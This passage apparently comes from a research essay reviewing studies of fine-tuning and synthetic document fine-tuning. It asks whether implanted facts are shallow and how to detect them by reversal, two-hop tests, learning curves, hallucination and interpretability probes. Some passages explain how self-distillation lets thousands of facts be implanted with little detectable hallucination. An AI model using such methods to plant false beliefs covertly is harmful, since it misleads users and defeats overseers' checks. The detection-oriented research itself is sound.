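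A model that has switched to a shortcut should still contain the old facts, and there is some evidence that it does. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then, at the end of training, on a small number of known ones. The fine-tuning data included no facts about the people in the test, but the model's accuracy on them came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known and unknown facts together worked much less well. Training on known facts last also helped with types of fact that those late examples didn't cover. A few questions about other people could not have restored the old facts if the new ones had erased them.

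Zucchet's results seem to contradict Dang's, because attention in the biography models changed very little while old knowledge collapsed. Zucchet's team attributes the collapse to the feed-forward layers, since a small network without attention layers behaved similarly when taught new pairs of names and attributes. The contradiction may come from the format. The biography models kept training on the same kind of text and had already learned where to attend in it. Question-answer fine-tuning introduces a new format, and Ghosal's theory assumes that the model is still learning how to attend to it. If format explains the difference, interference should occur with any kind of training text, while the shortcut should mainly affect models that are learning to answer questions.

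### Learning speed as a signature

Models reportedly learn unfamiliar examples more slowly than familiar ones, even though both are in the same fine-tuning set and so come equally late in training. In Dang's experiment, after three passes the model answered over 95% of the known training questions but only about 50% of the unknown ones, which took 20 passes to reach the same level. The model already had the answers to the known questions and only had to learn how to present them, whereas it had to learn the answers to the unknown questions too.

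Gekhman and colleagues take the slow fitting of unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning as support for the view that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Slow fitting can't establish that, because nobody measured how quickly the model learned similar facts when they were new to it in pretraining. A matched control would use facts that were just as unfamiliar when they first appeared in pretraining, and compare the gain per exposure in the two phases.

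The closest evidence doesn't suggest that models learn facts more slowly when they are introduced later. Chang and colleagues found no clear decline over pretraining in how much a model gained from each exposure to a fact. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about one group of people after another and found that later groups became easier to learn, probably because the model had already learned where to look for names and facts. This continued until the falling learning rate slowed learning overall. In that set-up, slow learning would be weak evidence that a fact was introduced early.

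And because slowness shows only in the training curve, it can't help an observer who has only the finished model.

### Hallucination as a signature

As a whole-model effect, hallucination tends to show up in facts other than the implanted ones. In Kaplan's main experiment, the fine-tuned model answered 94.6% of the newly learned questions correctly and 78.0% of the old ones. The likelihood ratio for a wrong answer is therefore

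$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fine-tuned})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pretrained})}=\frac{0.054}{0.220}\approx0.25$$

An observer who thinks a fact has a 50% chance of being implanted should lower that to about 20% after the model gets it wrong. These figures overstate how well the model recalls new facts, since it was trained on those exact questions many times. But they show that a wrong answer from a damaged model can be evidence that the fact was not implanted.

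Learning new facts can also damage implanted ones. The old facts in Dang's main tests had been added after the model's original pretraining, and training on the next batch damaged them badly. The damage depended on how strongly the model had stored a fact and how closely that fact resembled the new ones.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with an untouched copy measures how far accuracy has fallen. A second copy, fine-tuned for just as long on known facts in the same format, is needed to measure how much of the fall comes from the new facts. In Kaplan's experiment, that copy ended at about 96% accuracy, so the new facts accounted for nearly all of the loss. The test questions should also cover facts that the original model knew equally well, since half-known facts are easier to lose.

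A lack of hallucination is weak evidence that nobody implanted new facts in a model, because some training methods can prevent hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues first trained their model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then added the unknown facts and used self-distillation, which penalizes predictions that differ from the copy's. This reduced the loss of old knowledge from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less. Someone who used self-distillation, or chose new entities unlike any the model already knows, could implant thousands of facts while causing little hallucination.

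### Training on documents instead of questions

Most of these experiments fine-tune models on short questions, while synthetic document fine-tuning uses running text. Zucchet's experiments on biographies are the best evidence that document-style training can also destroy old knowledge. But the biographies were much more uniform than synthetic documents, and the models were tiny and knew only biographies.

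Dang and colleagues joined their questions and answers into continuous text and trained on it as in pretraining. Accuracy on birth years fell from 65.5% with known facts to 56.0% with unknown ones. When they cut the batch size from 16 to 1, which produced many more updates from the same data, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. Shorter text chunks and ten times as much data also increased the number of updates and had similar effects. A pretraining-style format therefore doesn't prevent this loss of accuracy by itself. The text still consisted of questions and answers, though, so these results don't show how training on varied documents would affect accuracy.

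Synthetic document recipes differ from these experiments in ways that should reduce the damage. They often implant one fact or a small set of related ones, and in the interference theory the harm grows with the number of new facts and their overlap with old ones. Many recipes mix in ordinary web pages, which act as a kind of replay. They also often use LoRA, which helped a little in Kaplan's tests. Accuracy on old facts ended at 83% with LoRA and 78% without it.

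The other kind of hallucination may be harder to avoid. Sutradhar and Roger's models became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, and interference from a single implanted fact seems unlikely to explain this. A habit of treating any entity mentioned as real would explain it better, perhaps by disturbing the internal features that mark an entity as known. To find out how much the format matters, an experimenter could teach one model a set of unknown facts through questions and teach another the same facts through varied documents. Once both models recalled the facts equally well, the experimenter could test them on old facts and on people who don't exist.

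## Which signatures should show inside the model if the knowledge is shallow

Reversed questions, two-hop questions, learning curves and hallucination rates all measure behaviour. Shallowness is a claim about what happens inside the model, so anyone who uses it to explain the signatures relies on three premises:

1. A shallow fact is poorly connected to the representations the model uses for related facts and tasks.
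2. That poor connection causes the model's failures.
3. Existing instruments can detect it.

If all three hold, shallow implanted facts should leave a trace in the model's activations or weights. That trace can separate them from pretrained facts only if matched controls lack it.

### What counts as a connection

The first premise is true by definition, but it can make the argument circular. If "poorly connected" only means that the model fails to use the fact, poor connection can't explain the failure. A researcher needs a measure of connection that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

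Shi provides one such signature, the relative distance between the model's activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of" and its activations for the country's own name. The LEGIBLE method reduces this distance in training. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance to the new country was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, so the phrase had moved slightly away from the country that the model had just learned to name. LEGIBLE reduced the distance to 0.16.

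A fact can also be well connected for one purpose and not for another. In Feng and colleagues' layer-freezing experiment, the model could use facts confined to the last eight layers as the second step of an inference but not as the first. A defender of the premise can respond by dropping the idea of a single depth and specifying which task and which part of the network a claim of shallowness refers to.

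### Whether poor connection causes the failures

For two-hop questions, there is good evidence that the model's internal representation of the bridge country affects its answer. Pasting in the right country's activations repaired many of the fine-tuned models' answers. When Shi put the old country's activations back into models trained with LEGIBLE, accuracy fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. The link also appeared in models trained with methods that don't successfully repair the bridge. These models answered 36–45% of questions correctly when the bridge resembled the new country in most of the relevant layers, and 14–24% otherwise.

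But on fill-in-the-blank questions, poor connection accounted for only about two thirds of the shortfall. Pasting in the new country's activations brought fine-tuned Qwen models to 54–55%, while the same intervention on the untouched model gave 68%. Fine-tuning had therefore probably damaged something else too.

A more serious objection is that pretrained facts have the same weakness. Shi took facts that Qwen already knew and retrained them with LEGIBLE, which added no new information. Accuracy on two-hop questions with other second facts rose from 75% to 89%, so the original facts were less well connected than they could have been. The second premise still holds, but it supports only the weaker prediction that implanted facts should be less well connected than matched pretrained ones, since pretrained facts can be poorly connected too.

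### Whether the instruments can detect it

Tools for inspecting a model's activations can miss a connection that exists. The logit lens, for example, converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Shi tried it on 1,302 real facts that Qwen could recall. When Qwen was about to state the answer, the answer was among the lens's top ten words for 78% of the facts. At the end of a phrase that described the answer without naming it, the figure was at most 0.1% in layers 8 to 26. Yet Qwen answered 75% of two-hop questions correctly when it knew both facts, so it was probably using information that the lens couldn't detect.

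Patching, which copies activations from one place to another, can mislead in the other direction. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* describes self-patching, in which the experimenters ran a two-hop question, copied the activations for the entity it named from one layer into another, and let the model continue. On newly learned biomedical facts, with the most effective choice of layers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%. Copying in activations from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4%.

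This suggests that the model had stored the facts in layers where it couldn't use them. However, copying a late activation back to a middle layer also gives the model extra layers to process it. That can't explain the whole effect, because copying early activations forward, which skips layers, worked too. More importantly, the main experiments include no pretrained facts for comparison. Shi cites work by Biran and colleagues in which a similar intervention restored two-hop answers in models without implanted facts.

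A training method based on the same diagnosis pulls the named entity's middle-layer activations towards its later-layer ones. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models, but when Shi tried it on facts that replaced old ones, accuracy was 23%, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning.

So the third premise holds only if the experimenter uses the same method on matched pretrained facts and follows up the results with an intervention. Failing to find a fact with the logit lens alone is little evidence that the fact is shallow.

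### Features that mark an entity as known

One candidate for an internal trace is the mechanism by which a model recognises an entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{h}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

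Most weights $a_j$ are zero for any given input. Each direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ is called a feature, and it "fires" when its weight is above zero.

*Do I Know This Entity?* tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The paper then scored each feature by how much more often the feature fired on one group than on the other, and selected those that separated the groups best across all four types. One feature fired on *12 Angry Men* and LeBron James, and another on the invented *20 Angry Men* and a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The most general features were in the middle layers.

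Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the entity's name in the parts of the model that retrieve the entity's attributes, even for entities the model knew. The effects were weaker in larger models, and the interventions were strong, about twice the normal size of the activations.

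Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, has a related circuit. Its "can't answer" features are on by default in conversations, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Turning up the known-entity features during the Batkin question makes the model name a sport, apparently at random.

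The circuit can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led the model to decline to answer.

#### Should they fire for an implanted entity?

If someone implants a new fact about Michael Jordan, the known-entity features will fire whether or not the fact is shallow. An invented person is a better test, but the result depends on whether the features track knowledge of facts about an entity or recognition of its name. Ferrando's labels can't separate the two, because models usually know more about familiar names. The Karpathy case suggests that recognition can be enough to trigger the features. If so, an invented person who appears in thousands of synthetic documents should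 trigger them even if the model's knowledge of that person is shallow.

It would be more informative if the model could state several facts about the invented person while its unknown-entity feature kept firing, because that would mean it had stored the facts without connecting them to its usual check for familiarity. The matched control would be real people with equally few mentions in pretraining. The experimenter would also need names the model had never seen, because fine-tuning might have made the known-entity feature fire on every name.

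Ferrando's main experiments included 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features fired more often on these, as expected. These experiments included no entities added by fine-tuning, so a natural next step would be to fine-tune the models on facts about those songs and repeat the test.

### A prediction for each signature

#### Reversal failure

Reversal failure should look the same inside the model for facts learned early and late in training, if exposure is matched. The phase of training made no visible difference to reversal in the experiments by Golovneva and colleagues, so a missing reverse link isn't evidence that the knowledge is shallow. Separate entries for the two directions of a fact aren't evidence of this either, since even models that can reverse facts seem to store them that way.

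#### Two-hop failure

If implanted facts are shallow, the bridge entity should be readable from the activations, but later layers should fail to use it. To test this, an experimenter has to know which layers use the bridge. Shi found that pasting it into layers 2 to 10 of Qwen helped, but pasting it into late layers was too late to help. From about layer 24, the model no longer needed to attend to the bridge.

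The clearest example of a usable bridge that later layers fail to use comes from a small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on symbols. They copied the bridge's activations from one fact into a two-hop question that reached the same entity by another route. As training went on, the model more often kept its correct answer after this swap, even when the activations came from facts that had only appeared alone. Yet the model still failed when it had to use such facts as second hops. The failure didn't depend on late learning, so this pattern alone can't show that a fact was learned late.

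Shi's fine-tuned models mostly failed in a different way. Their own activations at the bridge usually still resembled the old country, which counts against the prediction for facts that replace old ones. The prediction could still hold for new entities, since an invented person has no old country.

#### Slow learning

Training on an unfamiliar fact should change the weights more than training on a familiar one. For an answer with probability $p$, each training step pushes its score up in proportion to $1-p$. For a familiar answer with $p=0.9$, $1-p$ is 0.1, and for an unfamiliar one with $p=0.001$, it is 0.999. Optimizers rescale these pushes, so the total change won't be ten times as large, but it should still be larger because the unfamiliar fact also needs more steps.

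The final representation of a fact may not show how long the model took to learn it. Measuring the weight change requires a copy of the model from before training, which an outside observer may not have.

#### Hallucination

Hallucination should change how the known-entity features fire. They may fire less on familiar names if the model forgets old facts, and more on unfamiliar names if it answers questions about people it doesn't know. Averaging over all names could hide both effects.

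Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts reduced attention to names, and increasing the activation of Ferrando's unknown-entity feature has the same effect. That feature might therefore be responsible for the reduction Dang and colleagues found, but this is an inference from two separate studies.

Representations of familiar entities shift during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift in a middle layer, at the last token of real place names, as one minus the cosine similarity to the original activations. Drift rose to about 5% as the model learned the question format. It stayed at about 5% when the new places had random identifiers or when the team used self-distillation, but reached about 11% when ordinary fine-tuning taught places with realistic names. Nobody has established whether the extra drift runs along the known-entity directions.

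The table gives derived predictions, not measurements.

| Signature | Derived prediction | Instrument | Matched control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal failure | Early and late facts equally lack a reverse link | Probability of the right name compared with random names; probe for a link between the two directions | Pretrained fact with the same exposure, stated in only one order | A reverse link for the control but not for the implanted fact |
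| Two-hop failure | The bridge is readable, but later layers don't use it | Probe at the bridge, then patching in the layers that look for it | Pretrained fact of equal rarity, with the same second hop and as little practice in combination | An unreadable bridge, or the same pattern in the control |
| Slow learning | A larger weight change, but no difference in the finished representation | Comparison of weights before and after learning; probe on final activations | Fact that was equally unfamiliar when pretraining introduced it, learned to the same accuracy | No larger weight change, or a probe that still separates slow facts from fast ones |
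| Hallucination | Known-entity features fire less on familiar names or more on strangers' names | Sparse autoencoder at the last token of the name | The same names in an untouched copy and in a copy fine-tuned on known facts | More hallucination with no change in these features |

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

More broadly, fine-tuned knowledge may be shallow because fine-tuning may leave a model's existing abilities mostly intact and add small changes on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, call these changes a wrapper. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer mostly to count the letter *a* in strings, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding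 one.

When the model had seen little counting of *b* in pretraining, it tended to use this shortcut. The model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but a linear probe could still recover that count from its activations. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. Retraining on the old task also restored it faster than a comparison model learned it.

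The team found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned several to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Two of these models put twists in 12% of their stories before retraining, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 300 steps, the two models had reached 69% and 81%, and the control had reached 44%.

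#### Later evidence

Some later results fit this view. Ferrando's features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests chat training reused a mechanism already in the base model. Kaplan's team fine-tuned a Qwen model on general instructions while changing only its attention weights. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 38.8% to 47.2%, about 70% of the gain from training all the weights.

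But the same method taught the model almost no new facts, and ordinary fine-tuning, which did, disturbed the representations of old facts. The wrapper experiments also used low learning rates, a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the evidence for wrappers was weaker at the higher rate. Recipes for synthetic document fine-tuning use rates close to Llama 3's average pretraining rate, although the comparison is only rough because of LoRA.

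#### From skills to facts

Fine-tuning can only act as a wrapper if there is existing knowledge underneath, such as the old fact when fine-tuning replaces a known one. Shi's models almost always named the new country, while the activations in the middle of the network mostly still resembled those for the old one. This looks much like a wrapper, but LEGIBLE also used fine-tuning and did change those activations. The shallowness therefore depends on what the training rewards and isn't a limit of fine-tuning itself.

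When a model learns a fact about an invented person, it can reuse its machinery for recalling facts, but it has to store the new content somewhere because no existing fact can supply the answer. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found that models retrieve fine-tuned facts at the entity's name and at the last token before the answer, with similar results for real, invented and overwritten entities.

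A single fact is a small amount of information however the model learns it, so finding it in only a few neurons or a low-rank weight change wouldn't show that the knowledge is shallow. A better test would adapt Jain's retraining experiment. After training a model to replace France with Japan as someone's country, the experimenter would retrain one copy on France and another on a country that was never the answer. If the model learned France much faster, the old fact had probably survived the replacement. France and the never-correct country would need to be equally likely answers for people in general, so that the difference in speed didn't just reflect France being a common guess.

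### When behaviour and internals disagree

Behaviour and internals can each match those of a comparable pretrained fact or differ from them, which gives four combinations.

A researcher would want an implanted fact to produce normal behaviour and to look similar to pretrained knowledge inside the model. Facts taught with LEGIBLE come close. Qwen combined them with other facts more often than it did its original facts, and the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in every question. The internal match is partly a result of the training method, because LEGIBLE trains on the same distance that Shi then measured. But the models did just as well on the 75% of questions that described the bridge in words absent from training.

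If fine-tuned knowledge is shallow, abnormal behaviour should come with different internals. Shi's ordinary fine-tuned models have both, and patching showed that the wrong bridge was a cause of their wrong answers.

A model can also behave normally with different internals. Jain's model counted *b* correctly as long as each string had one more *b* than *a*, but failed when this pattern broke. Similarly, an implanted fact can pass tests if the training documents state its consequences and the model memorises them. Questions about consequences that aren't in the documents would reveal the memorisation. Other internal differences may be harmless. For example, the recency trace that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found shows when a model learned a name, but needn't affect how the model uses it.

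The last combination, abnormal behaviour with similar internals, is easy to misread. In Zhang's small model, the bridge was intact even in questions that the model got wrong, so an experimenter who examined only the bridge might conclude that the knowledge was well connected. To test whether such a fault is related to fine-tuning, the experimenter would have to examine how the later layers process a pretrained fact that had also never appeared in combination with another.

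## Whether facts added late join the model's existing representations

All of these tests compare an implanted fact with a pretrained one, but a model can also recite some pretrained facts without being able to use them.

### Memorized in pretraining and still out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li found a clear case in the invented biographies they also used to study reversal. They pretrained a small model on only one biography of each person, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the other half. The questions ran from the name to the fact, like the biographies, so the reversal curse can't explain a failure.

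After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates. Larger models and more training didn't help, even with 682 million parameters and 1,350 exposures to each biography.

The text made the difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
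|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The model learned every fact in the table in pretraining. If the matched controls came from the first row, a failure would give a likelihood ratio of only $1/0.903\approx1.1$, even if implanted facts always failed. Slocum and colleagues found that variety also matters for implanted facts.

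### Whether the name leads to the fact

To see how the model had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li froze it and trained nearly linear probes on its last layer, allowing a small adjustment to the input embeddings. They trained one set of probes to predict all six facts from several points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, these probes predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until just before it appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could predict nearly all the facts before any of them had appeared.

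Another set of probes used only the activations at the person's name. Their accuracy closely tracked how well each model answered questions after fine-tuning. If a weighted sum of these activations is enough to recover a fact, the fact is linearly encoded there, and fine-tuning can teach the model to give it as an answer.

The next-token loss doesn't require the model to link the employer to the person's name. It rewards the model for predicting the employer from any earlier text, which in the fixed-order biographies always included the person's birth date and birth city. These have $200\times12\times28\times200\approx13.4$ million possible combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people would share both with someone else. The model can therefore learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta, and ignore the name. That link doesn't help it answer a question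 that gives only the name. Shuffling the sentences makes this shortcut unreliable, because the employer is sometimes the first fact after the name.

Varied wording may help for another reason too. In the one-layer model analysed in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, pretraining ties an answer partly to the phrase that introduces it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning then has to connect the question format to those phrases. It needn't revisit every fact, but it has to cover enough of the phrases. As a rough version of the argument, suppose each fact appeared with $K$ of $R$ possible phrases, and fine-tuning covers $N$ facts. The chance that fine-tuning misses a given phrase is

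$$\left(1-\frac{K}{R}\right)^N\approx e^{-NK/R}$$

With 50 phrases and 20 fine-tuning facts, that is 67% if each fact appeared with one phrase and 12% if it appeared with five. The biographies also used about 50 phrases for each type of fact, but fine-tuning covered 50,000 people, so it must have covered the phrases many times over. Missed phrases therefore probably don't explain the failure there. A likelier cause is the facts between the name and the answer, which the one-layer theory leaves out.

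A model's ability to use a fact about one person can also depend on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to pretraining, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the people with one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text hadn't changed. Adding general text instead of the celebrity biographies didn't have this effect.

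Another remedy was to include the questions about half the people in pretraining, alongside the single biographies. Accuracy on questions about the other half was then 86.6%. So a model can memorize a fact in a form that later fine-tuning can't make usable, even though slightly different training on the same text would have.

These results could mean that a large model stores an implanted fact about a new person in its representation of the person's name, even if the implanting text is repetitive, because its pretraining included varied text about many other people.

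### Adding new cities to a map

The facts in the biographies were mostly independent, so they had little shared structure for a new person to fit into. Other kinds of knowledge do have such structure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts a lookup table, which holds only the pairs stated in the training text, with a geometric memory, where the positions of representations also reflect relations the text never stated. Its experiments on graphs found geometric memory in transformers. A fact added late could therefore be represented within this geometry or stored outside it as a separate entry.

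Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built an experiment in which the right place for each new entity is known exactly. The world consists of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. A small transformer never sees their coordinates. It reads only lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where the city identifiers are random numbers. There are seven tasks:

- the distance between two cities
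- the area of a triangle
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether a city lies inside a shape
- whether two line segments cross

A model trained on all seven tasks formed an internal map of the world. Park could see this map by plotting the cities' activations along the directions in which they varied most, a method that doesn't use the cities' locations.

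Park then added Atlantis, a cluster of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Park fine-tuned the model on 100,000 lines from one task, each mentioning at least one Atlantis city, along with 20,000 lines of the original data and a few examples of every task that don't mention Atlantis. The new cities change no existing answer, so unlike most implanted falsehoods, they don't conflict with anything the model has already learned.

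After learning the new Atlantis cities from angles, the model could also use them in the other tasks, but after learning them from distances, it could use them only for distances. The second result is close to the definition of shallow knowledge. The distance data contained enough information to locate the new cities, because the distances to three cities that aren't in a line fix a point exactly, but the model didn't add them to its map.

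#### Reading the new cities' coordinates

To check the model's map of cities directly, Park trained linear probes to predict each city's two coordinates from the model's activations in the fifth of its six layers. The training set had 4,000 ordinary cities and none from Atlantis, so the probes can locate an Atlantis city only if the model encodes its position in the same way as the others. Probes trained on Atlantis cities might learn a separate code for them, which would hide the difference.

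Park ran this test on models that had learned Atlantis from two tasks, covering all 21 possible pairs. The probes located the new cities fairly well when neither task was distance, but their errors were nearly ten times larger when one was. Models trained on distance and another task were also worse at using Atlantis across the seven tasks. The distance data was harmful, since these models repeatedly did worse than the better of the two models trained on a single task, which one would expect them to roughly match.

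To check whether a cluster of cities in the middle of an ocean is just hard to place, Park pretrained another model with Atlantis in the data from the start. The probes located its Atlantis cities as accurately as any others.

The control with Atlantis in pretraining doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because that model also learned the cities from all seven tasks and at a learning rate 30 times higher than in fine-tuning. A closer control would add Atlantis late and with all seven tasks. The comparison between pairs of tasks is cleaner, because all those models learned the new cities late. Some integrated them much better than others, so learning about a new entity late doesn't by itself prevent the model from integrating it.

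#### Hidden spaces

A possible explanation for why distances were worse than angles comes from separate models that Park trained on each task alone. The models trained only on distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, and their representations were unusually dissimilar to those of the other models. Park calls such a task divergent.

The proposed explanation is that the seven-task model has "hidden spaces" in addition to the map that shows up in plots and probes. These are other directions in its activations that a divergent task can use. Fine-tuning on distances may store Atlantis there, where the other tasks don't use it. A model can therefore answer questions using a shared map and still fail to update that map when it learns something new.

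The evidence for this is indirect. The probes' errors show that Atlantis isn't encoded in the usual way, but they don't show where the model encodes its positions, and Park describes the findings as correlational. A more convincing intervention would shift an Atlantis city's activations along the probe's directions until the probe gave the right coordinates, then ask the model an angle question. If the answer improved, the missing map position was probably causing the failure.

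### Two maps that fine-tuning couldn't join

In Park's experiments, the model had to fit new cities into a single map it had already learned. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used nearly the same set-up to study how much the map itself matters, but their fine-tuning added a new task instead of new cities.

One study pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. It then fine-tuned each model to find the signed angle between two line segments joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a model could do well only if it represented both on a common map.

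The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, where guessing would score 0.06. Most models did well on questions within a group, including many that failed across groups, so success on the fine-tuning task did little to predict which models would fail across groups. The random seed for fine-tuning mattered much less than the one for pretraining.

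Copying one model's representations into another showed that they were partly responsible. Yang and Park took a model that generalized well (the teacher) and continued pretraining a poor one on ordinary data with an extra loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}=\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2$$

which pulls the poor model's layer 5 activations towards the teacher's. They kept this loss on during fine-tuning. It raised the accuracy of two poor models from under 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the same models to match the teacher's output probabilities left them at 0.07. Two models can therefore give much the same answers now and still differ in what they can learn next.

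In a separate test, Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates to the model throughout training, which raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates had no effect, so the improvement came from the correct geometry. Copying a teacher recovered only part of the possible gain.

#### Groups that never met in pretraining

The experiment most relevant to implanted knowledge used models whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed two maps, with little to fix their relative position. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs on these models scored above 0.20 on the combined questions.

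Yang and Park then introduced the missing relations late by fine-tuning such models on all seven original tasks with questions that mixed the two groups. The two maps partly mixed but didn't merge. Accuracy on the new task averaged 0.11, and none of the 25 runs passed 0.205, Yang and Park's threshold for generalizing. Copying the layer 5 activations of a teacher pretrained on mixed data raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32.

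The 25 failures are weaker evidence than they look, because they came from only five pretrained models, each fine-tuned five times, and the pretraining seed largely decides the result. Of the 278 ordinary models, 216 (78%) also missed the threshold. Even if the late data had made the five models just like ordinary ones, all five would fail about $0.78^5\approx29\%$ of the time. The shape of the maps after fine-tuning is better evidence that they hadn't merged.

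Copying the teacher's activations shows that a network of this size can hold and use a joint map. But it isn't a fair comparison with fine-tuning on text, because those activations already contain the map.

The 100 new Atlantis cities joined the model's existing map when the fine-tuning task was suitable. Placing them among thousands of fixed cities may be much easier than moving two established maps relative to each other. If the same holds for language models, a new person or town should be easier to integrate than a fact that connects two subjects the model has always represented separately.

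### Active and inert facts

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied full-sized language models and real facts. They call a fact active if a model can build on it when it learns something new, and inert if the model can recall the fact but can't build on it in a given task. Their test works like this:

1. Take a relation that the model knows from pretraining, such as the continent each place is in, and measure how often the model recalls the right answer.
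2. Train a linear probe to read the answer from the model's activations at the last token of the place's name, and test it on places left out of its training.
3. Give each answer a random animal as a label, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia.
4. Fine-tune the model on the animals for some of the places. The prompts describe emblems in an invented novel, so "Paris" goes with "crab" without contradicting anything the model knows. The training text never mentions continents.
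5. Ask for the emblem of a place that was not in the fine-tuning data, such as Munich. The right answer is "crab".

The model was never trained on an emblem for Munich. It can only give the right one by using what it has already learned about Munich and Paris.

Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned all the emblems it was trained on, but performance on new places varied a lot between relations. The best predictor of that performance was how well the probe had read the original relation before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92.

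Some relations might score well on both measures simply because they are easy. The team therefore controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how many possible answers the relation had, how many subjects were in the fine-tuning data, and how often those subjects appeared in a large pretraining corpus. With all four controls at once, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and success on new subjects was still 0.70 to 0.82. Recall predicted success on new subjects less well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 that fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy.

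The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. A model that assigns a zebra to Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The implied wrong answer was among the probe's top three answers for the subject in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the team shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It was among the pretrained model's own top three in 11.5% of them, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

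One interpretation is that fine-tuning does much the same job as the probe. If a direction in the activations already separates European places from Asian ones, the model only has to attach "crab" to one side and "zebra" to the other. This makes the correlation less surprising, but the correlation still gives "well connected" a meaning that experimenters can measure before fine-tuning. The study didn't test whether making a relation more linear improves generalization, so the evidence that linearity is the cause remains indirect.

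All 70 relations came from pretraining, so the study does not directly test whether implanted facts are inert. It does show that a model can build on some pretrained facts much better than others, and that it can recall two relations equally well even when only one is active.

### Putting implanted facts through the same test

Experimenters could also run this test on implanted facts, but they would have to implant a whole relation in which several subjects share each answer. A single claim, such as one about the right temperature for baking cakes, has no other subjects to generalize to.

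The original protocol needs at least five answers, 25 subjects for fine-tuning and one held-out subject per answer, which makes a minimum of 30 implanted facts. With only five test questions, each would count for 20 percentage points, so a larger set would be better. For example, the experimenter could invent 100 towns and place 20 on each of five invented rivers. The experimenter would implant these facts through varied documents and check that the model recalls them, then train the probe, replace the rivers with animals, fine-tune on 80 towns and test on the other 20.

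Choosing a matched control is the hard part. A model can infer that Munich is in Europe from its German name, its neighbours, its football club and much else, but it has no such support for a river randomly assigned to an invented town. If an experiment compared these rivers with the continents of real cities, the implanted facts would probably look inert just because they were arbitrary. The control should be a pretrained relation that is equally hard to guess from the model's other knowledge, with similar exposure and recall.

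Learning the animals could also damage the implanted river facts before the model can build on them, since Dang and colleagues found that a new batch of facts can badly damage an earlier one. The experimenter should therefore retest recall of the rivers at the end, and do the same for the control.

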